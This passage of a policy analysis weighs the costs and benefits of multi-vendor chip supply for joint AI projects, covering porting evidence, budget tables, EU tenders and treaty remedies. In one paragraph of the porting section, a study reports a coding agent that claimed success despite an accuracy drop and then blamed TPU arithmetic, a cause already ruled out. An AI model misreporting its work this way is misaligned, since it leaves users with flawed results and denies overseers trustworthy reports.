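Splitting the orders between two manufacturers would make each engine cost more, because a manufacturer's cost per engine falls as it builds more, and each would build fewer. A 70/30 split would lose less of this saving than an even split, so adding a second manufacturer costs less if it gets the smaller share of the orders.

GAO calculated that competition would have to save 12.3 percent under the equal split, or 10.3 percent under the 70/30 split, to repay the investment. Dividing the extra cost by $53.4 billion gives only 8.4 and 6.7 percent. GAO's figures are higher mainly because the government would pay for development up front but collect the savings over decades, and because GAO assumed no savings on the first five production lots. GAO thought the required savings were realistic because, according to Air Force documents, a similar contest over the F-16's engines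 saved about 21 percent in its first four years. In 2010 GAO repeated the calculation with newer costs and got almost the same result, 10.1 to 12.6 percent.

The Pentagon ended the contract for the F136, the F-35's second engine, in April 2011. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2011) reports that the Pentagon's full study in 2007 found a slight advantage in having one engine, while a partial update in 2009 found a slight advantage in having two. Officials cited the $2.9 billion they would need by 2016 as a main reason for stopping. GAO replied that competition would be hard to justify if short-term cost always came first. In 2014, when the F-35 had only one type of engine, an engine fire led the Pentagon to ground the whole fleet for about two weeks. A joint AI project that depends on yearly contributions from finance ministries would face the same temptation to save money in the short term by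 dropping a second supplier.

The AI case differs from this one in two ways. A chip buyer would lose little from the practice effect, because even a €6 billion order is only about six days of Nvidia's data-centre sales. Splitting the order wouldn't make the chips more expensive to produce, though it might weaken the project's case for a discount. Second vendors have also paid customers to switch. AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion in the AI developer Anthropic when AMD won a large order from it (James 2026, *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*). The chip research firm SemiAnalysis describes OpenAI's right to own up to 10 percent of AMD's shares as an "equity rebate".

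The other difference puts the AI project at a disadvantage. Either engine would have fitted any F-35, but software written for Nvidia's chips has to be changed before it can run on Google's.

### Running the same models on three kinds of chip

Anthropic has more experience of using several chip vendors than most laboratories. Its *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services* describes a strategy of using Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. In August and September 2025, three faults overlapped, and users complained that its Claude models were giving worse answers.

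InfoQ (2025) describes three faults. The first sent some requests to the wrong group of servers, affecting 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. The second, a wrong setting on the TPU servers, corrupted the output of three models for four to nine days. The third was a hidden bug in the TPU compiler, the program that turns a model's code into instructions for the chip, and it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

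Two of the three faults arose in TPU software, so a laboratory using only Nvidia chips would have avoided them, though it would have had Nvidia's bugs instead. The bigger problem with having several platforms was that the faults were harder to diagnose. Each fault produced different symptoms on different chips, so the complaints did not point to any one explanation. Anthropic had to deny that it was secretly reducing quality to save money, in a statement quoted in *17th September 2025* (Willison, 2025). Each additional platform also requires more testing. After each software change, a laboratory with four models has four combinations of model and chip to check if it uses one kind of chip, and twelve if it uses three.

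Meta also mixes vendors. Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026) write in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* that it runs Nvidia and AMD chips beside its own MTIA accelerators to reduce costs and avoid lock-in, although much of its past work was specific to Nvidia. Their paper on training with AMD chips has 58 authors. Even if some of them worked on it only part-time, that is a lot of engineers for a publicly funded laboratory to find.

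### How far AI has cut the cost of porting

Most developers write their models in PyTorch, a framework that handles most of the chip-specific details for them. PyTorch runs kernels, short programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on one type of chip. The PyTorch code may need few changes for a new chip, but the laboratory would have to rewrite any kernels it wrote itself in CUDA.

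daily.dev's *An exclusive tour of Amazon’s Trainium lab* reports that PyTorch programs can move to the newest version of Amazon's Trainium chip with a one-line change. Frontier's *AWS TorchNeuron Opens PyTorch to Trainium. NVIDIA’s Hardest Lock-In Survives* (2026) agrees that Amazon has removed an important obstacle, but says that CUDA-specific kernels and gaps in the unfinished software still determine whether a customer can leave NVIDIA. A frontier laboratory writes many of its own kernels for speed, so it should expect much more work than a one-line change.

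Porting a large scientific program by hand can take months, according to *Kaizen* (2026), a paper on testing AI-translated code. AI has made porting much faster. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that Claude Mythos Preview had taken about three days to get one of the company's models working on AMD's MI355X chip. Sina's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) reports that this work usually took dozens of engineers six to twelve months, and that the AI had written or ported nearly all the kernels. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, concludes that CUDA matters less if AI can write such code.

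Accounts differ on how much software Claude moved to AMD's chips in three days. 李's *一周末打通AMD全套适配* reports that one engineer left Claude running over a weekend on a rack supplied by AMD and came back to a complete port. But Sina found a note in Anthropic's material that limits the three-day figure to prompt processing, the step in which a model reads a request before answering it. The figure therefore excludes training and the rest of the model's operation. Anthropic also had a reason to exaggerate, since it was selling shares at the time and AMD was about to invest. Still, a drop from months to days is too large to attribute to exaggeration.

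Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026), in *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, tested a wider range of programs. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, move ten research projects from Nvidia GPUs to Google's TPUs, and checked the results themselves. Eight projects kept their main result, or at least matched what the original code did on a GPU. Running the agent took a median of $9.74 and less than two hours per project.

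Moving the projects took many attempts. Of 70 runs, 53 failed, 26 of them without an error message. People had to step in 2.4 times per project on average. The test also used only small experiments that fit on a single chip, and excluded projects that looked especially hard to move.

In one case, the agent moved a project from one TPU to four. The program finished normally and the agent reported success, but accuracy had fallen from 86.53 to 84.89 percent. To keep training stable, programs limit, or "clip", the size of each correction to the model. The original code clipped a single correction based on all 32 examples in a step. On four chips, each chip clipped the correction from its own eight examples before the chips averaged them, which changed the calculation. When asked to explain the drop, the agent attributed it to the TPU's arithmetic, which the single-chip run had already ruled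 out. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips, so it offers many more chances for this kind of mistake.

In *AMDKernelVault* (2026), 75.5 percent of the AMD kernels that GPT-5 wrote from PyTorch code compiled, but only 24 percent gave correct results. Common errors included running steps in the wrong order and dividing the data poorly. GPT-5 is an old model by now, and current ones should do considerably better.

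Computer-checked proofs may reduce this problem. *LARK* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to reason about AI-written kernels. It first supported Nvidia's language, CUDA, and adding AMD's, HIP, took about a third as many lines of code. The changes included the number of threads that run in step, which is 32 on Nvidia's chips and 64 on AMD's. If testing tools carry over this easily, checking code for the second vendor's chips will take less work than for the first's.

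Writing the code for new chips has become cheap. Most of the remaining cost is in proving that a model learns as well in a large run on the new chips as it did on the old ones. That takes expensive machine time and people who can tell whether a run is going well.

### Training on Google, AMD and Huawei chips

Google's TPUs are the strongest evidence that a laboratory can train frontier models without Nvidia. Google trains its Gemini models on them, and Saari and Wu note that TPU-trained models were among the world's best by late 2025. Apple is a better comparison for a joint project, because Google designs the chip and has written software for it for over a decade. Apple trained the server model it announced in 2024 on 8,192 TPUs. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic, another outside customer, wanted at least a million.

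In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI ran a nearly controlled comparison of AMD and Nvidia chips. It trained its open model OLMo twice, once on AMD chips in the Finnish supercomputer LUMI and once on Nvidia A100s. After two trillion tokens (fragments of text), the two versions scored almost the same, so AMD's chips did not make the model worse, although it was a small one with 7 billion parameters. In 2025 the American start-up Zyphra trained a somewhat larger model on 1,024 of AMD's newer MI300X chips.

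Larger tests on AMD chips have been shorter. In 2023 researchers ran part of the training of a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 AMD chips in Frontier, a US government supercomputer, and reached 32 percent of the chips' peak speed. Meta reached 38 to 43 percent with Llama 3 on Nvidia's H100s. The models and chips were too different for a strict comparison, but the gap is a reasonable guess at how much speed an early user of AMD chips might lose. Anthropic's order for two gigawatts of AMD capacity suggests that the company expects to close the gap. The first gigawatt is due in the first half of 2027.

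Moving to another vendor's chips can be hard for a laboratory that hasn't prepared for it. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run for its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site. The reported problems were unstable chips, slow links between them and weaker software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and used Ascend only to run the finished model.

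Huawei itself had succeeded by then. In 2025 it trained a model with 135 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend chips, and a larger one with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000, at 30 percent of their peak speed. In January 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu released a smaller image model that it said it had trained entirely on Ascend. A joint project would, like DeepSeek, be training on chips that another company designed. AI agents may make this easier, since Sun and colleagues mention several that now write and tune code for Ascend.

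### How much work a second vendor's chip does per euro

AMD's chips are cheaper than Nvidia's, so they can be slower and still be good value. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of owning AMD's MI355X at $1.50 an hour for a very large buyer, compared with $1.73 for Nvidia's B200 and $1.03 for Google's newest TPU. SemiAnalysis also measures what it costs to produce text with each chip, both for the GLM models and for three other families in *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*, *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar* and *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*.

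| Model | Nvidia system | Cost per token on AMD's MI355X |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 to K2.7 | B200 | From 18% lower to 160% higher |
| MiniMax M2.5 and M2.7 | GB300 | 10% to 51% higher |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB200 | From 6% higher to 5.4 times as high |
| GLM 5 and 5.1 | GB200 | 7 to 12 times as high |

The ranges are wide because the result depends on how quickly each user must get an answer. With Kimi, AMD did worst when Nvidia's machine could handle hundreds of requests at once, and outperformed Nvidia's when both handled about nine. AMD's worst results were against Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system.

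AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* argues that a benchmark Nvidia presented used settings that favoured Nvidia, and that under other settings the MI355X was clearly cheaper than the GB300. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026) found AMD's chip ahead on two models and behind on one. The AMD chip produced more text per dollar on all three, because it rented for $4.71 an hour compared with $7.80 for the B200. A cloud company that specialises in AMD hosted those tests. The 40 percent gap in rental price is much larger than the 13 percent gap in the cost of ownership, so a project that rents has more reason to try AMD than one that buys.

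Software can change these figures within weeks. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* shows that the cost of running one DeepSeek model fell 40 percent on AMD's MI355X from its 12 October result. It fell 56 percent on Nvidia's B300 from its 2 October result, so the AMD chip became more expensive relative to Nvidia's.

All these tests measure running a finished model, and there is much less public data on training. The cost of training also depends on who operates the cluster. ICLE's *Build AI, Don’t Block Access*, a policy brief opposing strict European-only cloud rules, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that training on a third-tier provider's cluster costs about 15 percent more than on a second-tier provider's, even at the same hourly price, because more of the paid time is wasted.

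### What European governments have bought

European governments already buy supercomputers jointly through EuroHPC, an EU body that shares the cost with participating countries. EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers* counts twelve so far. Three recent orders show how the choice of vendor has worked out:

| | JUPITER | Alice Recoque | LUMI-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Germany | France | Finland |
| Accelerators | Nvidia | AMD | AMD |
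| Builder | Eviden (now Bull), with ParTec | Eviden (now Bull) | Bull |
| Hardware contract | €273 million | Part of about €550 million, with running costs | €388 million |
| Ordered | October 2023 | November 2025 | August 2026 |
| In use | September 2025 | In stages from 2026 | Second half of 2027 |

These prices don't show which vendor is cheaper, because the machines are from different generations and include different amounts of storage and ordinary processing. Delivery times don't distinguish the vendors much either. JUPITER's Nvidia section took almost two years from contract to opening, and LUMI-AI should take ten to sixteen months.

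LUMI-AI and JUPITER differ most in the software their users need. LUMI-AI will replace a machine that has used AMD accelerators since 2022, so its researchers have already ported much of their code to AMD's hardware. JUPITER's users mostly work with Nvidia's CUDA. EuroHPC as a whole has two vendors, though most of its sites manage only one kind of accelerator. A joint project with several sites could copy this arrangement at little cost. But its largest training run would still have to fit on one site's machines, and would stop if that site lost its vendor.

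LUMI-AI combines European and American parts, according to *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bull, which the French state owns, supplies the cooling and the network between the machines, and the Finnish company Nokia supplies the data-centre network. The accelerators, main processors and storage software are American. If Washington refused the export licence, Europe would lack the chips needed to run the machine.

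### The price of a home-grown chip

Europe has been trying to replace some of the American parts. The European Processor Initiative began in December 2018 with about €80 million and later received about €70 million more. Its main product is Rhea1, a general-purpose processor from the French company SiPearl. SiPearl planned it for about 2022 but didn't finish the design until July 2025. The JUPITER supercomputer opened that September without the section that is supposed to use Rhea1. The initiative's two grants combined equal about five days of Nvidia's research and development spending, which was $12.9 billion in its 2025 financial year.

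Rhea1 is not an accelerator, so it wouldn't replace Nvidia's chips even if it were on time. A newer EU programme called DARE, with €240 million for its first phase, includes a chip for running AI models. Britain had an accelerator company, Graphcore, which raised about $700 million and made working chips. It sold too few of them, and the Japanese investor SoftBank bought it in 2024. A joint project could at least promise such a company a customer.

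Rich AI developers get custom chips faster by hiring experienced design firms. OpenAI already has a custom chip, which SemiAnalysis estimates costs $1.47 an hour, close to the cost of AMD's chips. Martindale (2026) reports in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* that Anthropic is developing one too, with Samsung as the likely manufacturer. *Anthropic Eyes Custom Chips Amid $30B Claude Surge* puts the development cost of such a chip at about $500 million. That figure is thinly sourced, but the order of magnitude is plausible.

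### A budget for a €10 billion facility

Suppose a joint project has €10 billion for five years and would spend €6 billion of it on accelerators, servers and networks. With one vendor, it has none of the extra costs. With two, it gives the main vendor 70 percent of the hardware budget (€4.2 billion) and the second vendor 30 percent (€1.8 billion). The low, middle and high cases rest on these assumptions, which are guesses informed by the evidence above:

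- Weaker discounts raise the price of all hardware by 0, 2 or 5 percent.
- The project employs 40, 80 or 150 extra engineers for five years, at €300,000 each a year.
- Test runs take up machine time worth 1, 2 or 3 percent of the hardware budget.
- The second vendor's chips do 0, 15 or 30 percent less work per euro.
- Separate spares and field support cost 1, 2 or 3 percent of the second vendor's share.
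- The second cluster starts useful work 1, 3 or 6 months late, out of a useful life of four years.

To get a third source of chips, the project also pays to design its own. In the low case, it funds one generation at $500 million (about €430 million), hires another 100 engineers for the software, and gets chips that do 30 percent less work per euro. In the middle case, it funds two generations and hires 200 engineers, and the chips do 45 percent less work per euro. In the high case, the two generations each cost 50 percent more than planned, the project hires 300 engineers, and the chips do 60 percent less work per euro. The project spends €300 million on the new chips in all three cases.

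| Extra cost, € million | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker discounts | 0 | 120 | 300 |
| Porting staff | 60 | 120 | 225 |
| Test runs | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| Less work per euro | 0 | 270 | 540 |
| Spares and field support | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| Delay | 40 | 110 | 225 |
| **Total for two vendors** | **180** | **775** | **1,525** |
| Third design | 670 | 1,295 | 1,920 |
| **Total with a third design** | **850** | **2,070** | **3,445** |

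In the middle case, using two vendors costs the project about 8 percent of its budget, or 13 percent of the computing power it could otherwise have bought. Adding a third design raises the loss to about one-third of that computing power, which is a lot for a laboratory trying to keep up with the frontier. Even the high case may be too optimistic about the third design, since Europe's first processor took more than six years.

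Competition could offset some of this cost. In the middle case, the second vendor would pay for itself if having two bidders lowered the price of all the hardware by 13 percent. The break-even price cut is 3 percent in the low case and 25 percent in the high case. The F-35's auditors put their break-even saving at 10 to 12 percent and thought it realistic. Nvidia's profit margin is high enough to allow cuts of this size, but while chips are scarce it has little reason to offer them to a small customer.

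The second vendor also reduces the damage if the first stops supplying. With the substitution formula used earlier and a σ of 3, losing a vendor with 90 percent of the spending multiplies the cost of computing by 3.2, but losing one with 70 percent multiplies it by only 1.8.

A cheaper option is to do the porting without buying the second cluster. The engineers and test runs would cost €240 million in the middle case. Half of that could rent 16,384 AMD chips for about 75 days at Signal65's price, enough to find the faults that appear only in large runs. In the earlier hold-up example, being ready to switch saved the members €1.5 billion if the vendor tried to exploit them. Spending €240 million on readiness is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such an attempt is above 16 percent. For a full second vendor, which costs €775 million, the chance would have to be above 52 percent, unless competition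 also lowers prices.

Porting software to a second vendor's chips is the cheaper option, but it only works if that vendor has chips to sell when a dispute arises. ICLE expects supplies of advanced processors, memory and packaging to stay tight until at least the end of 2027. A project that relies on porting should therefore also pay for the right to buy the second vendor's chips, with a delivery date in the contract.

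### Risks that every vendor shares

The extra money helps against some threats much more than others:

| Threat | Does a second American vendor help? | Does the project's own design help? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia raises its price or delays delivery | Yes | Yes, once it works |
| A faulty generation of chips | Yes | Yes, once it works |
| TSMC stops production | No | Only if Samsung or Intel makes it |
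| Memory shortage | Hardly | Hardly |
| The US government refuses a licence | No | Probably not |

TSMC makes Amazon's Trainium3 and SiPearl's Rhea1 as well as the chips of Nvidia, AMD and Google. Samsung is the most promising alternative to TSMC, so Anthropic's reported choice of Samsung is worth watching. But a chip made by Samsung would still need memory from one of the same three firms, and could fall under American export rules.

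A US refusal is the threat most likely to lead to capture, and neither option in the budget does much to counter it. Buying more machines before any dispute starts would protect the project better against that threat. In the middle case, a second vendor costs €775 million, which would buy 13 percent more accelerators from the first vendor. These would age like all the others, but the US government couldn't block their delivery because the project would already have them.

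## How plans for joint AI projects deal with supplier power

A joint project can protect itself by buying machines early, which requires no one's permission. Most other protections depend on a promise from a supplier or its government. The best time to ask for such a promise is before the members sign the charter, so the requests in the current drafts matter.

### What the written proposals promise

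The philosopher William MacAskill wrote Forethought's plan for an Intelsat-style project, which he calls work in progress. The project would have nine founding countries. Five already share intelligence: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen because their chip industries give them "hard power when it comes to AI development". MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join, though Taiwan could become an ordinary member. Its omission is odd in a plan built around the chip supply chain, since Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all leading accelerators.

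The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that agree not to train their own frontier models, and later members could buy the remaining 23 percent. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States would win every ordinary vote. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or excluding an applicant, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block them.

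The draft treaty in the plan's appendix omits the requirement for the founders' consent, so major decisions need only two-thirds of the votes. This could matter a lot, because companies can buy equity but get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and their shares weren't counted, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5 percent, enough to make major decisions alone. MacAskill presumably didn't intend this, since the plan is supposed to put "meaningful constraints on US power".

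Even with the founders' consent restored, Washington could use export licences to get around it. If four founders refused its request to exclude an applicant, it could withhold licences until the applicant withdrew. The draft treaty has no clause against this. It gives members the "ability to purchase frontier chips (e.g. H100s or better)", but sets no quantity or delivery date. The plan's firmer supply commitments are from the other countries to the United States, as a reason for Washington to join.

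The treaty would also put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. If Washington licensed new chips only for the American half, and they were 2.25 times as fast as the old ones (the peak-speed ratio of a B200 to an H100), the American share would rise from 50 to 69 percent within one chip generation. The other members could complain that this broke the treaty, but enforcing the treaty is a major decision, which the United States could block with its 52 percent of the equity. The members would also find it harder to leave because they would have promised not to do their own training runs above 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval.

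Haydn Belfield, who studies AI governance, proposed a similar project in 2025: a partnership of the US government, its allies and AI companies to carry out frontier training runs. Belfield combined it with a chip agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. A published test would improve on rules that the US Commerce Department can rewrite without consulting anyone. But the supplier states could still refuse to honour the agency's decision, and a certified country would then have few other places to buy chips.

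*Building CERN for AI*, by the think tank CFG, sets out a design for a European laboratory that would give leading researchers "world-class resources and research autonomy" to build AI people can trust. A later CFG briefing on a European frontier AI body recommends a public-private non-profit and describes access to efficient computing as a key element. It discusses this access in terms of cost, citing an estimate that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models from 2027. A big budget is necessary, but it does not guarantee an export licence for chips.

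### Whose machines the European laboratory will use

Telecompaper describes the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) as part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese providers, and the Élysée calls its research "sovereign". The founding states are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. They plan to pool their own supercomputers, according to Paperjam's *IA*, but each state still has to decide how much to contribute. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news summary, gives the total as 100 million GPU-hours a year. If that is right, it equals about 11,400 accelerators running around the clock, or just under half of Germany's JUPITER supercomputer.

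These machines are European-owned, but their accelerators come from two American companies, Nvidia (as in Italy's Leonardo) and AMD (as in Finland's LUMI). The laboratory would therefore get two vendors without paying for a second cluster. EFAI also can't count on having any of these machines to itself. EuroHPC and six countries are paying for LUMI's successor, LUMI-AI, as Stanciuc reports, so Finland presumably can't lend out all of it.

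Borrowing computing time changes who has leverage over the laboratory. Since the machines are already installed, a refused export licence would do no immediate harm. But the computing centres hold the contracts with Nvidia and AMD, so EFAI can't negotiate terms with either vendor. The members also become suppliers, so a government that lost a vote could cut the hours it lends. The charter should set a notice period for such cuts.

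On 19 October 2026, the German government announced a partnership with Nvidia, reportedly worth hundreds of millions of euros, to bring more chips to the country. Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) commented on it in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* for the Science Media Center, which gathers experts' views for journalists. They thought the deal made sense but was no substitute for European control of hardware and software.

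Private funding could also be a source of influence. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) puts the private commitments at €800 million over five years, which appears to be most of the starting budget of just over €1 billion. It is not yet clear who made these commitments. Eight large European groups pledged joint AI projects around the same Paris summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, and the heads of ASML, Mistral and Siemens took part in a working session there. But that seems to be a separate initiative, so the eight may not be EFAI's backers. If a chip vendor or cloud company is among EFAI's backers, it would have influence inside the laboratory as a funder, in addition to its leverage as a supplier.

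A delayed chip delivery would hurt EFAI less than a laboratory racing to build the largest model. Le Fil IA says EFAI will study new architectures, such as models of the physical world. Researchers can test many such ideas on slightly old chips, though this advantage might end once an idea worked and they wanted to scale it up.

### What the gigafactory tender requires

The EU's planned gigafactories are further along. The main document is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). News reports give different sizes for the facilities, and McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports at least 100,000 chips for each. In the tender, that minimum applies only to the three large projects, and only after they expand:

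| Minimum for each project | Four medium projects | Three large projects |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Accelerators after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The accelerator figures are in H100 equivalents, so based on peak speed, a project could meet the 100,000 minimum with roughly 44,000 B200s. Participating states must at least match the EU's funding. The expansion depends on the EU's next long-term budget. In *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, Stan (2026) notes that the EU has committed only about €1 billion so far and that the chips are still American.

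The tender defines sovereignty as the EU's ability to "master key technologies and maintain autonomous control and oversight" of a gigafactory. It requires that Europeans control the company leading each project, and that qualified staff from that company or the host organisation do the critical technical work inside the EU. All data from the core operation, including telemetry, must stay in the EU and under a member state's jurisdiction. These rules would make it hard for an American cloud company to close an account or for American officials to observe the work.

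The rules on technology are much weaker. Bidders should present concrete plans for a "European-based and controlled software stack" that works within four years of the facility being ready. For hardware, they are only "encouraged to consider the introduction of European sovereign hardware solutions" in the second phase. A gigafactory could therefore run entirely on Nvidia chips for its whole life. The tender's section on sovereignty does not require a second chip vendor, a stock of spares or a plan in case the US government refuses a licence.

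The tender may already conflict with Nvidia's terms. Bids were due on 12 November 2026, and eighteen days later Nvidia announced its monitoring requirement for foreign neoclouds. A gigafactory that sells computing time closely resembles a neocloud. It would have to satisfy Nvidia's auditors while keeping its telemetry from foreign parties. The operator could perhaps do both by storing the data locally and releasing only a yes-or-no answer about each chip's location, if Nvidia accepted that.

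A joint laboratory that rented from a gigafactory might also have to wait for computing time, because commercial customers' jobs share the same schedule. Governments may ask for one undivided block of machines for a very large training run, but the operator need only provide it "on a best-efforts basis" and by mutual agreement.

In *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), Zuzanna Warso of the digital policy group Open Future warns that American hyperscalers may become "anchor customers", whose large early orders make a gigafactory commercially viable. They may run their part of the gigafactory as they like, and the services they sell from it "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". Warso cites a European Commission forecast that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will account for about 65 percent of Europe's demand for data centres by 2028. The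 EU could therefore end up helping to finance buildings for the firms it wants to depend on less.

The tender requires bidders that would get most of their income from a few customers to explain how they will manage this risk and to give a timetable for finding more customers in Europe. The screening of end users also applies to the hyperscalers' share "without exception", and a public body has to approve access for foreign organisations that raise security concerns. Even with these rules, a hyperscaler that paid for half of a gigafactory could threaten to leave, and the operator would have a strong reason to give the hyperscaler's jobs priority over a government laboratory's. Open Future expects the first selections in early 2027, and the names of the anchor customers will show how serious this problem is.

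### Which remedies work against which threats

Drafters can choose from at least six remedies, but none deals with all four things a supplier might do: stop supply, attach conditions, delay delivery or observe the project.

| Remedy | Stop | Conditions | Delay | Observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier state joins | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely | No help |
| Treaty guarantee of supply | Helps if honoured | Helps if the text bans them | Helps if the text sets dates | Only if the text limits it |
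| Stockpiled chips and spares | Buys time | Buys time | Buys time | No help |
| Prepaid capacity | Little help | No help | Helps | No help |
| Right to run the software alone | Protects installed machines | Helps a little | No help | Helps |
| Limit on each vendor's share | Helps against one firm | Helps against one firm | Helps against one firm | No help |

MacAskill's plan relies mainly on making supplier states members. A government that has invested in the project loses money if it withholds chips, and it can pursue many of its aims by voting. But its export laws remain in force after it joins, and membership may make it easier for its officials to observe the project. A charter could at least require a member that restricts supply to explain its reasons to the governing body, and suspend its vote on the dispute.

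A treaty guarantee has to be specific to be useful. The US Commerce Department has already written a precise formula in its rule limiting H200 sales to China to half of American shipments. A joint project could ask for a minimum instead of a maximum. For example, it might be entitled to buy 1 percent as many of each new chip as American customers do, starting no more than three months after those customers can. The treaty should also bar new conditions on existing orders, keep deliveries going during a dispute and require at least a year's notice before supply ends.

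The United States could still break such a promise. Congress changed the terms of Euratom's uranium supply in 1978 despite an agreement signed twenty years earlier. Arbitrators who ruled against the United States could award money but could hardly deliver chips. But promises have some effect. The 1959 agreement with France made it harder for the United States to refuse France uranium than to refuse it computers. A guarantee ratified by the Senate or written into an act of Congress would also be harder for the Commerce Department to undo than one of its own rules.

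A stockpile of chips doesn't depend on anyone's promise, but it quickly gets expensive for a project trying to stay at the frontier. Suppose chips keep getting 50 percent faster each year. To keep up for one year with a rival that replaces all its chips, a project would have to start with 50 percent more chips than it needed. For a project planning to spend €6 billion on hardware, that is an extra €3 billion. A stock of spare parts costs far less but doesn't keep the project competitive.

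Prepaying mostly helps against delay, and it gives the vendor the project's money before delivery. Under the gigafactory tender, public authorities instead commit in advance to buying computing time and pay in instalments over a period such as five years, so they keep most of their money if the service fails. However, the operators have to finance the chips themselves, which is one reason they may need hyperscalers as customers.

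The right to run software without the vendor is probably the cheapest remedy. The contract would include licences that never expire, permission to use outside technicians for repairs, and local copies of everything needed for attestation. Firmware is the hard part, because the project could fix it without Nvidia only if it had the source code and a way to sign new versions. Perhaps a neutral third party would hold these and release them if support stopped. Nvidia is unlikely to agree to that for a small customer, because anyone who stole the signing key could attack every other customer's chips. A separate key that works only on the project's chips would reduce the danger, but Nvidia would have to build it in before delivery.

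A limit on each vendor's share, say 70 percent, would protect the project against a government only if it counted all vendors from the same country as one. No project could meet such a limit for frontier accelerators today. A project could meet it for cloud services, storage and networks, where non-American products exist, and this would at least leave fewer ways for the US government to apply pressure.

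### Whether members could threaten back

Some members of a joint project might control supplies that the United States needs. EFAI's founders include the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Germany, where Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's most advanced machines. A wider project might also include Japan, with its materials firms, and South Korea, with its memory makers. If the United States threatened to withhold accelerators, these members could threaten to cut off the supplies that American chip companies need to make them.

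ASML is the most famous of these chokepoints, but the limits on its servicing in China showed that it is slow to use. In San Diego, an American subsidiary of ASML builds the light source for the company's extreme ultraviolet machines, so Washington could retaliate by cutting off that supply. The threat would be expensive even if Washington did not retaliate. ASML's sales were about €28 billion in 2024, so losing a tenth of them would cost €2.8 billion, nearly three times EFAI's starting budget.

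South Korea could act faster. Its two memory makers supply nearly four-fifths of high-bandwidth memory, which Nvidia needs to finish its accelerators. But Korean memory plants use American tools, the American firm Micron makes the rest of the memory, and South Korea relies on American troops for its defence. Japan's photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used to print circuits, probably contain the least American technology. They also keep for only months, so chip factories can't stockpile them for long.

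Japan has tried something like this against another American ally. In July 2019 it tightened export controls on photoresists and two other chip chemicals going to South Korea. It cited security concerns, but most observers linked the move to South Korean court rulings on forced labour during Japan's colonial rule. South Korean chip factories kept running, while the government paid for local substitutes and companies looked for other suppliers. Some Japanese producers lost business. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after a new South Korean government offered to compensate the victims through a domestic fund. Japan may have got part of what it wanted, but it took almost four years.

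Carrying out any of these threats would stop production of the chips the project's members were trying to get, because the project's own accelerators need ASML's machines, Korean memory and Japanese chemicals. The members could target plants in the United States and spare those in Taiwan, but more of Nvidia's production is moving to Arizona. The costs would also fall unevenly, because the Dutch government would risk ASML's business to help a laboratory that seven countries share. The other six couldn't order it to do so. The members could make the threat more believable by agreeing in advance to share the loss, which would come to €400 million each if ASML lost a tenth of its sales.

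Forethought is more optimistic. MacAskill suggests that other democracies form a coalition before they approach Washington, because they would bargain better together. Its threats might not need to be very credible, since the plan asks for little and leaves the United States in control of most decisions. This reasoning may hold for getting Washington to join, but it is less convincing as a defence later, when Washington might badly want something, such as keeping a model out of a particular country.

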